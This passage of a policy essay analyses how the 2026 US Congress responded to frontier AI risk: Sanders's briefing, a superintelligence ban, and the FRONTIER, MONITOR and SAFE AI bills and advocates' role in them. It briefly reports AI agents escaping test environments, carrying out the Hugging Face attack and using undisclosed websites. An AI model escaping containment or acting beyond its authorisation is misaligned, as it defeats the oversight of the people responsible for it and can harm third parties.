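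Cruz had led the fight to stop states from regulating AI, yet he would consider letting the federal government block a model. Coxon's post may have brought the senators together, but they probably did not start from nothing two days later. OpenAI was pressing for a law too, and emailed congressional offices on 9 September urging them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation".

The bill did not become law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026). Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack.

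### Sanders's briefing and the proposed ban

Bernie Sanders had proposed a pause in AI development before Coxon resigned. After Coxon's post, he invited senators of both parties to a private one-hour briefing on 16 September (Curi, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, 2026). The scheduled speakers were Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face attack. No one from a major AI company was on the programme (Stan, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*, 2026).

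The company briefings to congressional staff in April had covered hackers and Chinese copying. Sanders's speakers could discuss loss of control without defending a product, and Cotra could describe a real case from her own investigation. Tegmark was also on the programme, and a senator who already agreed with him invited the others. Outside advocates can get access this way to people who would not answer their emails.

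No account of who attended or what they asked seems to have been published, so outsiders can't tell whether the briefing changed any senator's mind. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg, who run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, have objected to such private meetings before. In 2023 they and Encode Justice wrote to Chuck Schumer to complain that his AI forums were off the record. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) call this a consequential mistake in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*. Senators may ask more basic questions when no cameras are present, but the public then can't learn how well they understand the answers.

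A week after the briefing, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press' *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as either AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or AI that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by undermining the US government. The first definition is closer to what most people mean by artificial general intelligence. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

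The second definition resembles the one in ControlAI's British bill. ControlAI has briefed congressional offices, so it might have influenced the wording. But anyone defining AI that could overpower a government might write something similar, and the congressional bill's summary doesn't credit an outside group.

### Three bills after the election

AI became part of the contest to lead the Senate after Democrats won both chambers in November. More than half of midterm voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. The question combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't show how many voters were thinking of AI safety and how many were thinking of their electricity bills.

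On 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper wrote to Schumer and Chris Van Hollen, the two candidates for majority leader. He asked for an AI select committee, independent evaluation of AI models, and consideration of a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves (Sen. Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Van Hollen replied with a plan that included mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies, liability for developers, and a joint committee of both chambers (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*).

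Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a select committee on AI in September (Keith, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*, 2026). In late November, Senate Democrats were still debating how best to move quickly (Associated Press, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, 2026). A select committee could give Congress some of the expertise it lost when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, but only while the committee lasted.

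Three bills stood out by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check the companies and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.
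- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. It too relies on independent organisations for the checks. Schiff introduced it on 3 December, according to the Targeted News Service.
- The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

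Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills, partly because its limits could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It was also the only one with a Republican sponsor. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, which is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

The executive branch was moving faster. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval system as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. A White House body called the SI Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Six months earlier, the administration had asked only for voluntary reviews. This change doesn't necessarily mean that anyone in the White House had come to agree with Coxon, since an official who thinks talk of extinction is nonsense can still want an auditor to check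 whether a company's agents might escape and attack a bank.

### Who helped to write the bills

The FRONTIER Act is the best-documented case of outside influence. When Obernolte and Trahan published their June draft, the consumer group Public Knowledge opposed it because it would stop states from passing even mild transparency rules. The sponsors rewrote the draft over the next seven weeks. The July version would override state laws only on the catastrophic risks the federal rules would cover, leaving states free to regulate child safety, privacy and consumer protection. Public Knowledge then endorsed it.

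This account comes from a release by Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. A sponsor seeking supporters has a reason to credit them generously, but the order of events is easy to check, and groups seldom get a clause changed so soon after objecting to it. Unions, other consumer groups and many House Democrats had made similar objections, so Public Knowledge can't take all the credit for the change.

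Other advocates also took part. Scott Peters, one of the sponsors, thanked "researchers, experts, and civil society advocates" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he thought it would be hard to pass. Encode's Nathan Calvin praised the sponsors for taking feedback seriously. Both comments appear in *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that leaves out critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) still wanted changes, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

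The origins of the other two bills are harder to trace. When Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer published their outline in November, Beyer said they were seeking input from "experts and safety leaders", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). They didn't name anyone who had helped to write it. Schiff doesn't seem to have named an outside author for the MONITOR Act either.

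The main ideas in the 2026 bills are older than the bills themselves, as the table shows.

| Idea | Bill in 2026 | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to shut down a model | AI Kill Switch Act | California's SB 1047 (2024); ControlAI's "kill switch" amendment in Britain (March 2026) |
| Independent audits | FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act | SB 1047; early drafts of New York's RAISE Act |
| Published safety plans and incident reports | FRONTIER Act, SAFE AI draft | California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act (2025) |
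| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | Licensing proposals in 2023 from Blumenthal, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Orpheus |
| Limits on the pace of development | SAFE AI draft | The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause (2023); the AI employees' statement (July 2026) |
| Ban on superintelligence | Sanders and Casar's bill | ControlAI's British bill, introduced two weeks earlier |

An earlier version of an idea doesn't prove that anyone copied it. Audits are standard in banking, so a legislator who had never heard of SB 1047 might think of them. Both California bills and the FRONTIER Act use a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used it before any of them. Some ideas came from companies as much as from advocates. Altman recommended licensing to Congress in 2023, and chief executives signed the employees' statement.

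The FRONTIER Act would have independent organisations check companies. California's earlier SB 813 covers the same kind of organisation, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the idea, praised the FRONTIER Act for using it. In June, the Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argued for licensing private verifiers because reliable tests for powerful models don't yet exist. It named METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as small groups already doing the strongest independent work. Congress could plan to rely on outside evaluators because some were doing this work before any law required it.

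On 16 September, the day of Sanders's briefing, a coalition that included ARI, Encode, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports wrote to the Senate. The groups asked for binding safety standards set by government, mandatory independent evaluations, and freedom for states to go further (ARI 2026). The SAFE AI draft largely meets all three requests, and the revised FRONTIER Act meets the last two.

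The election explains at least the part about state laws better than the letter does. In July, Trahan needed Obernolte, who wanted to override those laws. By December, her party had won the House and he was no longer formally a sponsor. Maloy's support is harder to explain this way because she is a Republican. She said the SAFE AI Act would leave room for "Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Utah legislators had been defending their own AI proposals against the White House, so she may have been listening to them rather than to national advocates.

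### Events, company staff or years of preparation

Incidents are the simplest explanation for Congress's response. Trahan credited Mythos, Houchin cited the escaped agent, and Jacobs complained in November that companies' models "break out of test environments". A legislator who can point to an actual attack on a company no longer has to defend a prediction. However, the Hugging Face attack led to only a few bills, and general alarm came seven weeks later, after a post on X.

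That timing suggests Coxon's standing as an insider mattered. He had given up money to speak, which made it hard to accuse him of promoting his employer, and colleagues who still worked there supported him. The unnamed sources who told Semafor about the Senate talks also gave his resignation as the main motive. But insider status can't have been enough by itself. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then far better known than Coxon, signed a statement about extinction in 2023, and Congress passed no law on frontier AI. The obvious difference in 2026 was that AI agents had already escaped from tests. In the same week as Coxon's post, six research groups reported that OpenAI's agents had used at least ten websites the company hadn't disclosed, which may have caused some of the alarm.

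Years of preparation explain the contents of the bills better than either the incidents or the resignation. Alarmed legislators still have to decide which companies to cover, who will inspect them and what happens to companies that refuse. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors had answers by July because they could use state laws and because LawAI, Encode and others could comment on a long draft within weeks. This fits Kingdon's theory of policy windows.

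Being well informed about AI seems to have prepared Senator Schiff to act, but not to have made him act quickly. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, written five days after Coxon's post, Schiff (2026) said he had spent four years learning about AI from experts, companies and researchers, and had heard about the threat to humanity for years. He had put forward some bipartisan AI proposals in that time, but introduced his major package on frontier AI only in December 2026.

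In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to legislators. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop. Hashim favours strong rules and would probably be hard to please. The draft still helps to estimate how much influence the advocates added. If no advocacy group had worked on federal legislation, Congress would still have had a text to start from in the autumn of 2026, and it might well have been Anthropic's. The advocates' contribution is then roughly the difference between that text and the bills that members wrote, multiplied by the chance that one of those bills passes. That chance is still unknown, so the value of the advocates' work is too.

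The evidence so far suggests that incidents and Coxon's resignation determined when Congress paid attention, and that outside groups had their largest effect on what some members then proposed. Neither these events nor the groups' work has led to a federal law. How much the groups contributed to the proposals is also uncertain, because congressional offices rarely say where a clause came from.

### Evidence that could settle the question

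A dated record of what each member of Congress said about AI would help separate the effects of incidents from the effects of warnings by company staff. Researchers could repeat zroe1's search for every week of 2026. If incidents drove concern, many members should have begun mentioning loss of control after 21 July, and more should have done so after each new incident. If staff warnings mattered most, the increases should have followed the employees' statement and Coxon's post. The record would have to distinguish members who described the danger from those who only said that Congress must act.

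Early drafts would be better evidence about preparation. Researchers could compare their wording with state laws, advocates' model bills and Anthropic's draft, as readers could match a congressman's question about Zhipu to an article from OpenAI. The drafts' dates would be just as important as their wording, since a complete draft of the AI Kill Switch Act from June, for example, would show that the July incident had not inspired it.

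Public records won't be enough, because American lobbying reports list the chamber a group contacted and the subjects it raised, but not the members it met. Researchers would have to interview the aides who did the drafting and ask for emails and marked-up texts. They should do so soon, because once a worry becomes respectable, people tend to believe they always had it.

Advocacy groups know which members they had briefed before July, so they could also check whether those members proposed more specific measures in September than colleagues of the same party and seniority whom they had not yet approached. This comparison would be weaker evidence than an experiment.

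Legislators everywhere could read about the escaped agents and Coxon, but only some had AI safety groups nearby, so other countries offer a comparison that American advocates didn't choose. If a parliament that no group had briefed produced a bill as detailed as the FRONTIER Act within a few months, the years of preparation in Washington would look much less important. The new Congress will provide another test in 2027. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) shows that the incoming majority still had AI on its agenda in December, but members will soon have budgets and other crises to deal with. A few months without a serious incident would show how many of them keep working on AI.
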